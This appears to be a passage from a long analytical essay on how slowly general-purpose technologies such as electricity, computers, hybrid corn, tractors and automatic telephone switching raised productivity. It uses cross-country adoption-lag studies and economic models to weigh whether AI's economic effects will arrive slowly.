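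Complementary investments could cost far more than the computers themselves. David cites estimates that a personal computer might cost a business ten times its purchase price once support, maintenance and learning are included. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt wrote that the link between computers and productivity was visible in individual firms well before national productivity surged.

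Productivity gains from computers took so long to appear in the national figures partly because computers were a small share of the economy, and partly because one firm's gain can be its rival's loss. Triplett mentions a study of the stock market by Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul, which concluded that better information changed who made money without making the market more productive. A bank that buys faster computers to beat other banks to a trade would look successful in firm-level data but add little to national output.

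### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work and training people are investments, since firms spend money on them now and benefit later, but national accounts mostly treat them as running costs. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this accounting distorts measured productivity when a general-purpose technology arrives.

A hypothetical firm's staff work the same number of hours every year and produce 100 units. One year, the firm spends 5% of those hours redesigning how people work, so it produces only 95 units for sale. The redesign is worth another 5 units, but statisticians don't count it. The next year, everyone goes back to production. If the redesign earns a 20% return, it adds one unit a year, and output rises to 101 units.

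| Year | Measured output | Uncounted capital built | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| After the redesign | 101 | 0 | 101 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 6.3%, ending above its starting point and tracing a rough J on a graph. Total output never falls, and it later rises by 1%. That 1% is the return on an earlier investment, so a statistician who could measure the uncounted capital would record no growth in total factor productivity.

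In a whole economy, some firms are always redesigning work while others enjoy the results. What matters is which group is growing faster. In simplified form, the formula that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive is

true growth − measured growth = m × i × (g(I) − g(K)).

Here i is spending on the new technology as a share of output, and m is the uncounted capital that firms build for each dollar of that spending. The bracket is the growth rate of the spending minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose software spending is 2% of output and each dollar comes with five dollars of uncounted capital. Measured productivity growth is then one percentage point too low if the spending grows ten points faster than the capital stock, and one point too high if it grows ten points slower. If the two grow at the same rate, the error is zero regardless of how much firms spend on redesign.

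Research and development fits this last case. It comes with a lot of uncounted capital, but firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so the errors nearly cancel.

Estimating m is hard because nobody records this capital, so the three economists used stock market values. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and machines, the excess may reflect how the firm is organised. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. The method also assumes that investors price firms correctly, which is doubtful for technology companies in the late 1990s.

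When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a multiplier of this size to computers and software, the gap between measured and corrected productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. By their calculation, the J-curve therefore does not resolve the paradox Solow described. Software spending was growing so fast in the late 1990s that the correction raises productivity growth in those years, so the J-curve does not explain the surge as a delayed return on hidden investment either. The correction raises growth after 2004 by less, which makes the second slowdown slightly larger. They assumed that m stayed constant, and a rising m would weaken this result.

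The example of the firm also assumes that the redesign works. According to Triplett, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion. Triplett also mentions a failed system at the US tax agency that cost more than $3 billion. If a redesign fails, measured and real output both fall to 95. Statistics from the year of the redesign are the same whether it succeeds or fails. Disappointing productivity is therefore consistent with both a J-curve and waste, and telling them apart may take years.

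The same ambiguity applies to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought in 2018 might be starting its own J-curve. AI could explain the whole shortfall in American growth in 2017 only if each dollar companies spent on it came with about three or four dollars of uncounted investment. The researchers found this plausible for 2017, but AI spending in earlier years had been too small to matter much.

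### The dynamo as a guide to the computer

In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer treatment of the argument in his 1990 article, David said that people in 1900 could have complained about electric dynamos as Solow did about computers. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying that 1900 was as far from Edison's first power stations as 1990 was from the first microprocessor and memory chip.

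David chose electricity because it fitted the puzzle he was trying to explain. That is a good way to find a hypothesis, but it means the similarity between electricity and computing is not an independent finding. Someone looking for precedents for a quick payoff would have chosen a different technology. Computing's record after 1990 is a fairer test, since David could not have known it when he drew the comparison.

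In his 2000 paper, David argued that the personal computer had delayed the reorganisation of offices. In the 1970s, businesses bought machines for particular jobs, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. In the 1980s they replaced these with general-purpose computers, which could do more but were not designed around any particular job. Many businesses used them mostly as simple terminals connected to the company's mainframe. David compared this to the stage of electrification when factories had added electric motors but kept much of their shafting, and so were paying for two systems.

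Triplett thought the comparison with electricity was misleading because computers had become cheaper much faster. By his figures, the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, or roughly 15% a year. By David's own account, electricity did not start to get cheaper until its fourth decade.

Triplett thought this difference in price explained why electricity and computers were adopted in opposite orders. Electricity first went to factories in new places, while mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power was cheaper. Computers quickly replaced the mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters that did the same jobs, and new uses came later. Triplett expected those new uses to be worth less, since people computerise the most valuable tasks first. As a student he had to wait for computer time, but by 1998 the computer on his desk sat idle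 until he needed it. If he was right, the largest gains had already happened and there was no reason to expect a later surge.

David replied that Triplett had measured the wrong price. People need software as well as processors, and new software used up much of the extra speed. Sichel estimated that the price of hardware and software together fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. David admitted that comparing such different periods was peculiar, so he looked for years when electricity was about as young as computing had been. The price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

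These figures support David's analogy less than he wanted. They greatly narrow the thousandfold gap between the price histories, but computing was still getting cheaper about six times as fast at a comparable age. David's other reply was stronger. He said the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything around the technology, and firms still have to redesign their offices even when computers are cheap. Triplett's argument about low-value uses also depends on people already knowing which uses are valuable. He made it in 1998, when firms were only beginning to learn what they could do with the internet.

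Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts the size of the gains more than their timing. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) summarises his view that inventions such as electric light and running water were the easy ones to find, and that few of that importance remain. On this view, the surge ended because computing offered smaller gains than those earlier inventions. The decade of fast growth followed by a long slowdown fits Gordon's account rather well.

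Economic historians who compare individual technologies rate computers more highly. Kishtainy, drawing on work by Nicholas Crafts, says that steam brought gains in Britain only after 1830, and that computing's gains were faster and larger than steam's early ones. Crafts, quoted in *Computers, Growth, and Google*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, estimates that computing contributed more to American growth over 25 years than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity. This estimate is compatible with Gordon's view, because the rest of the economy may have been contributing less. But it does suggest that Solow's contemporaries expected too much from computers too soon.

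David said in 1990 that it was too early to give up on computers, and he was right. Productivity growth doubled within a few years, a surge that Pethokoukis says made him look prescient. The timing of the surge fits David's account less well. He had shown that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread. For factory motors, he dated that point to the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged. Computers provided 13.8% of the services of American business equipment in 1990 and, by his extrapolation, a little under 38% in 1997, when the surge had already begun.

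David's expectations for the following years were less accurate. In 2000, he thought that portable devices on wireless networks, companies dealing with one another online, and people working from home were likely to bring a sustained surge in productivity over the coming decades. The portable devices arrived much as he imagined, and by 2019 more than four billion people had mobile internet access, but productivity growth had halved by then.

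The length of computing's delay is as uncertain as electricity's. The productivity surge came more than forty years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s and about twenty-five years after the microprocessor. The microprocessor is the better starting point for judging how long offices took to adapt, since few of them could have bought a computer before it.

Triplett's point about prices helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Many factory owners had to wait for cheap power. Offices in the 1980s already had electricity and could buy a better computer for less money every year, so their slowness is better evidence that organisations take time to change. But the delay Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured inside firms was five to seven years, not forty. Their data covered only eight years, so they could not have detected a much longer delay.

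## Adoption lags across many technologies and countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries have, on average, begun using a new technology about 45 years after its invention, based on data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. This lag ends when a country starts to use the technology, whereas the forty years that American factories took to electrify ended when they had reorganised their work. Most of the countries in the data are also not rich, unlike the United States.

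Two later studies used the same approach and got similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries. The three studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent studies would be.

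### Reading a starting date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology reached a country from how its use grew afterwards, rather than looking up when, for example, the first telephone arrived. For each technology they had yearly quantities, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or the tonnage of steamships. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, such a quantity typically climbs steeply and then flattens. They assumed that a technology's curve has the same shape in every country, but sits further to the right if the country started later and lower if it uses the technology less intensively.

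The equation appears in a draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, in which the average lag was still 47 years. With their values for two constants filled in, it is

m = a + y + b·t + c·[0.3·ln(t − T) − 0.7·(y − l)].

Here m is the logarithm of the quantity in use, t is the year, y is the logarithm of national income and y − l is the logarithm of income per person. The vertical shift, a, reflects intensity of use. The sideways shift, T, is the year the country started using the technology, and the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and used the same values for every other country.

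The term a only raises or lowers the whole curve, so T has to be estimated from the curve's bend. The term ln(t − T) grows by 0.18 between a country's fifth and sixth years with a technology, but by only 0.02 between its fiftieth and fifty-first. If a country's merchant fleet is still growing quickly, after allowing for income, the country must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn used this reasoning to date the start of steam and motor shipping to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measured the lag from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, so it was 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria.

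The S-shaped curve would not have worked here, because it describes the number of adopters, while these data also reflect how much each adopter uses the technology. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) reports a test of the standard S-curve on data of this kind, covering 3,921 combinations of technology and country. The curve fitted badly in 53% of them.

Estimating an adoption date from the bend in a curve requires data from the years when the curve was bending, and a war or a long gap in the records can make the estimate unreliable. Comin and Hobijn rejected about a third of their 1,278 estimates, mostly because those estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Fink and colleagues rejected 43% of theirs. The assumption that all countries follow one curve held up better. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend differ between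 countries, they could not statistically distinguish a country's bend from the common one in 94% of cases, although noisy data would also make differences hard to detect.

### From steamships to 4G

The averages cover lags from a couple of years to more than a century. The American figures in this table come from the 2008 draft, which lists how far the United States was from the average for each technology.

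| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years, Comin and Hobijn's draft | United States, same draft | Average lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | – | – | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 78 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 49 |
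| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | – | 2 |

The mean is a poor summary of these lags because a few very long ones, for ships and railways, pull it up. In the 2008 draft, the median lag was 35 years, 12 years below the mean. Taken alone, differences between technologies explain 66% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain 29%. The lags of similar technologies are therefore a better guide to how long a new technology will take than the average across all technologies.

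### What the average means for the United States

The average adoption lag mostly reflects poor countries. In Comin and Mestieri's data, 22% of the country-technology pairs come from the 17 countries they class as Western, and 66% come from countries in the bottom third of the world by income. The United States started using every technology in the table earlier than the average country did, often by decades.

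Even the American lags are hard to interpret as measures of when use began. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of electricity to 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York, yet they estimate an American lag of 20 years. For passenger railways, the 57-year lag implies that American use began in 1882, thirteen years after Americans finished a railway across the continent. The draft says that the model fits passenger railways and telegraphs worse than other technologies, partly because their use later declined in the United States. But the electricity figure suggests that the problem is more general. The method finds the year in which a smooth curve would have had to begin to match the later data, which can be well after the first customers.

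The adoption lag also leaves out much of the time that reorganisation took. For electricity, the American lag of 20 years ended in about 1902, nearly two decades before factory productivity surged. For personal computers, the American lag of eight years ended in 1981, some fifteen years before productivity growth recovered.

*World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, follows countries further into heavy use by measuring how long ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain's usage lag for personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. Because the lags are measured against the United States, the American lag is zero by definition, so this measure can't show how slowly the United States adopted a technology either.

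The 45-year figure is therefore not a forecast that AI will transform the American economy in the 2060s, or at any other date. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, so the figure has already failed as a forecast of first use. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about what happens after first use, which adoption lags do not measure.

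### Do newer technologies arrive sooner?

All three studies find that newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years sooner after its invention, on average. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn had found that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War, but in the 2008 draft the trend is almost as steep before 1950 as after it. This suggests that arrival was already getting faster long before computers or post-war globalisation.

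Adoption lags have shrunk faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin and Mestieri estimated that the lag fell by about 1.1% with each later year of invention in non-Western countries and by 0.76% in Western ones. Their fitted lines put the lag for a technology invented in 1820 at about 79 years outside the West and 37 years within it, and for one invented in 1983 at about 14 and 11 years. Most of the acceleration therefore came from non-Western countries catching up with Western ones. At the Western rate, the lag takes about ninety years to halve. At the slightly lower rate of 0.68% that Fink and colleagues found for advanced economies, it takes about a century.

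The data also scatter widely around these lines. The year of invention explains 27% of the variation in Western lags in Comin and Mestieri's data, and 20% of the variation among advanced economies in Fink and colleagues' data. Nor can the trends continue indefinitely. Fink and colleagues' lines for advanced and developing economies cross at around 1980, and extending them past that point would imply that poorer countries get new technologies first.

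Fink and colleagues report a far sharper acceleration since 1990, with lags falling by 5.7% for each later year of invention. This acceleration comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which are successive versions of one technology. They advise caution about their estimate for advanced economies, which uses only 12 observations. The headline figures also need some caution, because the abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, while the paper's table gives 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G.

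Some of the apparent acceleration may come from when the data end. Comin and Hobijn's data ran to 2003, so no country could have had a lag of more than 20 years for the internet. A technology from the 1980s that was going to take fifty years to spread would not have been in the study. The cutoff can't explain all of the acceleration, since 99% of the internet lags were 11 years or less. But solar power shows how studies can miss a slow technology. Engineers at Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, yet neither of the earlier studies included solar power. When Fink and colleagues added it, they found an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's.

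A study by Michael Cox and Richard Alm, cited in Comin and Mestieri's 2014 chapter, found that the time a new product took to reach a quarter of its potential adopters in the United States fell over the twentieth century. This finding is more relevant to AI because it concerns a leading economy and covers how products spread after they first arrived. However, most of the products were durable goods for households, which can start using a microwave oven without redesigning anything.

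Adoption has accelerated, but in rich countries the acceleration is gradual and concerns the early part of the process. Technologies now reach people much faster than in the nineteenth century, which doesn't imply that firms reorganise much faster.

### Arrival without heavy use

Poor countries were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity of use by the height of a country's adoption curve, after adjusting for when the country started using the technology and how rich it was. The average country used a technology 47% as intensively as the West. Outside the West, relative intensity was about 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented. The fitted line falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983, although the year of invention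 explains only 11% of the variation.

This seems to conflict with *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), which found that countries' levels of use converged by 4% a year within a typical technology, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can be true, because late starters are on the steep part of the curve and gain on the leaders for a while. Comin and Mestieri measure the gap that remains once the curves have flattened, and compare it between old and new technologies.

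Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and intensity into a model of economic growth to estimate their effect on incomes. Between 1820 and 2000, income per person rose 3.9 times as much in Western countries as elsewhere. In the model, the two trends together widened the gap by a factor of 2.95. When the researchers held intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the gap in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. A country's long-run income depended more on how much it used new technologies than on how soon it got them.

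The same model produces a very slow industrial revolution. Comin and Mestieri assumed that the growth rate the best available technology could sustain jumped from 0.2% to 2% a year in 1765. Western growth in the model stayed at its old rate until about 1830 and reached 2% only by 1900. This is about the most direct support the cross-country data give Narayanan and Kapoor, because a sudden acceleration in invention leads to a gradual one in output. But the result depends on assuming the long adoption lags of the nineteenth century. With lags of two years instead of several decades, growth would start to respond much sooner, and the remaining delay would come from the time new technologies need to become a large part of the economy.

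Fink and colleagues think digital technology may have reversed the divergence in intensity. They put developing economies' intensity of use at 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. But for these networks they measured the number of people within range of a signal, so someone who lives near a mast but owns no phone is counted. The figures above 100% probably arise because the model adjusts for income, so a poor country where nearly everyone has a signal scores higher than a rich country where nearly everyone has one. For the internet, where the data are numbers of users, the average intensity in the working paper was still less than half the advanced-economy level.

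None of this shows whether rich countries now reach heavy use sooner than they used to. Both studies define intensity relative to the rich-country average, so that average can't show a trend, as Comin and Mestieri note. Fink and colleagues treat the flat line as a sign that advanced economies have always exploited new technologies fully, but their measure would produce a flat line whether or not that were true.

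Both sides of the debate about AI can therefore cite these studies. Anthropic (2025), in a report on how people use its models, said that AI was following the pattern of earlier technologies, but faster and with greater intensity. The fall in adoption lags from a century to a few years makes the faster pace easy to believe. Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that lags fell for two hundred years without any sign that deep use became automatic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly says that rapid uptake of AI suggests lower barriers than history implies, while the lack of an effect on the whole economy fits slow integration or the start of a productivity J-curve.

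### Choosing the year of invention

Every adoption lag depends on the year chosen for the invention, and that choice can matter as much as the statistics. Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibre to 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years. Fink and colleagues date it to 1924 and find 37. Fink and colleagues also date electric cars to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but Americans were driving electric cars around 1900, and starting then would add about seventy years to the lag. For 2G, 3G and 4G, they start with the first commercial launch. This makes the newest technologies in the table look faster, because it leaves out the years of development that count towards the lag for solar cells or mobile phones.

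*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives three possible starting points for a general-purpose technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For electricity, the breakthrough came between 1879 and 1882, with Edison's lamp and the Pearl Street station. The paper counts the 1896 transmission line from Niagara as the first usable product. If Comin and Hobijn had counted from Niagara, the average lag for electricity would have been 43 years instead of 57, and the American lag 6 years instead of 20.

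On this scheme, AI's breakthrough was AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The first usable product was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and the mass standard was ChatGPT in 2022. At the end of 2026, AI is fourteen years old counting from AlexNet, nearly eight from GPT-2 and four from ChatGPT. The paper counts from GPT-2 and finds that the use of AI at home has grown about as fast as household internet access did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts from ChatGPT, as the first mass-market product, and finds that AI has spread faster than the internet. The two comparisons also use different surveys, but moving AI's starting date by nearly four years would be enough to change the ranking.

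As with factory motors and office computers, the best starting date depends on the question, but a comparison needs the same kind of date for each technology. WIPO's report compares ChatGPT's first few days with the telegraph's four decades, which means it counts from the launch of a finished product for ChatGPT but from the invention for the telegraph, before its wires were in place.

### Which technologies are in the data

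Comin and Mestieri selected 25 technologies from a database of 104. They wanted major technologies with good records in both rich and poor countries, including records from the early years. They assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented in two centuries, and said they knew of no more comprehensive data. This is a reasonable way to study why some countries are richer than others, but it means that every technology in the sample succeeded in much of the world.

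Data on adoption lags leave out inventions that found a few buyers and disappeared, because they have no lag to measure in a country such as Nigeria. This makes diffusion look more certain than it is for a typical invention. The omission matters less for AI as a whole if one accepts that AI will be widely useful, because AI should then be compared with other successful technologies. It matters more for particular AI products, many of which will presumably fail.

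Rejecting estimates can also skew the sample. Fink and colleagues had 2G data for 110 countries but kept usable estimates for only 23, probably in part because their records begin in 2000, nine years after the first network opened. By then, the curve of coverage over time may have straightened in many countries. Across the three mobile networks, 17 advanced economies could have supplied 51 estimates, but only 15 were usable. The newest technologies have the most bearing on AI, and the evidence about them is thinnest for the richest countries.

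A larger problem is that few of these technologies are as broad in scope as AI. Liver transplants, fertiliser and blast oxygen furnaces for making steel all have adoption lags, but nobody expected them to change how most of the economy works. Electricity, personal computers and the internet fit the definition of a general-purpose technology. Steam is represented by ships and railways, and cars and trucks are debatable. Several entries are also closely related, such as rail freight and rail passengers, so the 31 technologies amount to fewer than 31 independent cases.

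Fink and colleagues' 1,275 usable estimates are very informative about how inventions reached countries such as Argentina and Kenya. But they add no cases beyond steam, electricity and computing to the evidence on how long a leading economy takes to reorganise around a general-purpose technology.

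## Studies of why adoption was slow

Adoption may be slow because people need time to adapt to a technology that is already good. They have to learn about it, rebuild their workplaces and change their rules. Adoption may also be slow because the technology is immature, and people hold off because it is still poor or expensive, or because they expect a better version soon. Either cause can produce the same S-shaped curve, so neither the shape of the curve nor the time adoption took is enough to identify the cause.

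Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires that adoption was slow mostly because people and institutions took time to adapt, not because the technology was immature. A delay caused by immaturity ends when the technology improves, so if AI is already highly capable, only the time needed to adapt gives a reason to expect slow effects.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines were bad, and more open-minded factory owners would not have sped it up much. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) recounts that Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could only move back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning a wheel. It also burned so much coal that it was practical mostly at coal mines. For a while, the best way to run a factory by steam was to pump water back upstream to drive a water wheel. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories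 and about a hundred to power ships and trains.

The same essay cites steam power and the electrified factory, which owners had to redesign, and concludes from both that AI adoption will take decades. Its reasons mix social constraints, which are a matter of adaptation, with poor reliability, limited memory and little ability to plan, which were faults of the models of 2024. Coding agents that plan and use tools through long tasks arrived within two years, so some of those reasons are already out of date.

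Most cases involve both causes. To separate them, researchers have to measure the technology's quality and price each year, estimate how many people would have wanted it on those terms, and check whether adoption lagged behind that estimate.

### Hybrid corn and the price of seed

American farmers used to plant corn saved from their own harvest. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more, but its offspring do much worse, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. In 1918, a plant breeder found an affordable way to make hybrid seed. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 0.7% of their corn land in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948.

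Zvi Griliches wanted to explain these differences between places. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same kind of curve to the records of each state and crop district:

share of corn land under hybrids = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

Here t is the year, K is the share's final level, b sets how steeply the share rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its final level if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5. By fitting the curves, Griliches reduced a large body of data to three numbers for each place, which he could then try to explain.

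Southern farmers started planting hybrid corn late mostly because they lacked suitable seed. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, stresses that hybrid corn was a breeding method that breeders had to apply again for each climate. Good hybrids for the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region around Iowa, appeared in the early 1930s, but the South had few until the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the places where they could sell the most. Griliches dated the arrival of good seed by the year in which a district planted 10% of its corn land with hybrids. Slow farmers would also make that date later, but the districts ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93) when he used the year in which hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in field trials.

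Once farmers could buy good seed, how fast they switched depended on how much they stood to gain. Griliches assumed hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on land that was already productive. Farmers switched fastest in and around Iowa, where yields were high, and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. In the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids leveled off at 30 to 60% of corn land because they were unprofitable on much of it.

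Learning accounted for a few years of the delay. Farmers doubted the new hybrid corn seed, and almost none planted all their land with it the first time. Griliches thought a large advantage would convince them sooner than a small one because it is easier to notice. He also conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers tend to occur together, so his data could not fully separate the effect of low profits from that of, say, less schooling.

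Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that even Iowa's farmers had been right to wait before planting hybrid corn. In trials across the state between 1926 and 1933, hybrids yielded about 9% more than ordinary corn, and only 7% more in the district that adopted them first. The gain was about four bushels an acre on a typical farm and perhaps six on a very good one. Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to recover the cost.

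Sutch thinks the few farmers who bought hybrid corn early were responding to salesmanship, much of it from Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company and then became Secretary of Agriculture. Hybrids became more attractive after the drought of 1936, when, according to one seed dealer, they yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm in many parts of Iowa. The next year, hybrids' share of the state's corn land rose by 21 percentage points. The varieties also kept improving, by more than a bushel per acre per year over the next half-century.

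Sutch's calculation uses the lowest corn prices of the Depression. At the late-1920s price of 80 to 85 cents a bushel, four extra bushels would have just about covered the same $3. Even at that price, hybrids would have been only a marginal purchase for the typical farmer, whereas Griliches had treated them as clearly superior from the start. If Sutch is right, much of what looked like slow learning in the early 1930s was also due to the immaturity of the hybrids.

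Little delay remains after that. Iowa took about seven years to go from 10% to almost complete adoption, and slower regions took perhaps twelve to go from 10% to 90%. Griliches later wrote, in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity* (1998), that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve that rises simply because time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried another model, in which adoption rose because hybrid yields improved and seed prices fell.

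### Tractors without friction

By 1920 only 4% of American farms had a tractor. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) opens with this case and calls the gap between the technology available and the technology people use a "diffusion deficit". It attributes such gaps mostly to the need to reorganise work.

Economists had also thought farmers were slow to adopt tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers switched much faster in the later decades. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

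In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri estimated how many tractors there would have been if nothing had held farmers back. In their model, nobody has to learn anything, find a loan or rearrange a farm. Each year, farmers rent the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Manuelli and Seshadri ran the model with the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, then compared the number of tractors it predicted with the real number.

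They allowed for two things that sticker prices don't show, the first being that tractors improved. They used the prices and specifications of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate what buyers paid for each feature, and found that the quality of the average tractor had more than doubled. The price of a tractor had hardly changed, but the price of a given amount of tractor work had fallen by about a third.

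The cost of labour also mattered, because horses need more of it than tractors do. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Keeping horses therefore made economic sense in 1933 but was expensive by 1950.

With changes in both wages and tractor quality included, the model closely matches the actual spread of tractors, including its S-shape. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. When they held quality at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade. They conclude that farmers adopted tractors about as fast as they should have, which would leave no delay for adaptation to explain.

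That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and they estimated how readily farmers swap one for the other from the same history they wanted to explain. They also adjusted farm productivity each year so that total output matched the real figures, and used five-year averages of prices, which they admit partly stand in for the costs of adjusting. These choices make the model's good fit less impressive. However, its results for farm employment, which it was not designed to explain, had a correlation of 0.73 with the real figures.

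Their own results also show traces of delay. After 1940, farmers in the model get rid of their horses much faster than real farmers did. The model also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given. If manufacturers improved tractors slowly because they had few customers to learn from, the model has shifted some of the friction from farms to factories rather than ruled it out.

Still, the study seriously weakens the tractor as an example of slow adaptation, because it shows, at the least, that farmers who kept horses for decades need not have been slow to adapt. Manuelli and Seshadri think diesel locomotives may be similar. American builders made the first in 1924, but railways switched in the 1940s and 1950s, after the engines had improved and wages had risen. They call it an open question how far the result generalises.

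### The telephone operators

The telephone company AT&T is a better case for adaptation. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch for connecting calls in 1889, but AT&T's operators kept connecting them by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half of the company's workforce. AT&T didn't replace its last local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

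*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021) studies why mechanical call switching took almost ninety years to replace AT&T's telephone operators. AT&T is a useful case because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply. It had plenty of capital, knew the technology well, and made its own equipment.

Adoption was slow for the first three decades partly because of the switches themselves. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found no real savings and no better service. The switches could not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities, and it opened its first dial exchange in 1919.

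But the operators' work was also tied to nearly everything else the company did. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who were lost. Replacing them required new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings, and the public had to learn to dial. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they could not do on a dial with only numbers. Someone had to come up with the idea of printing letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the name.

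James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross use a small model to show why this matters. Suppose each of a firm's activities depends on one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating the shared task saves α/2 per activity, automating the activity's own task saves another α/2, and having both done the same way, by hand or by machine, saves β. The cost of each activity is then

- 1 − β if both tasks are manual,
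- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β if it automates both.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, running costs are 0.80 with no automation, 0.85 with only the switchboard automated, and 0.50 with everything automated. Whenever β is larger than α/2, automating only the switchboard loses money even if the machine is free, so the firm must either pay to automate everything at once or keep its current system.

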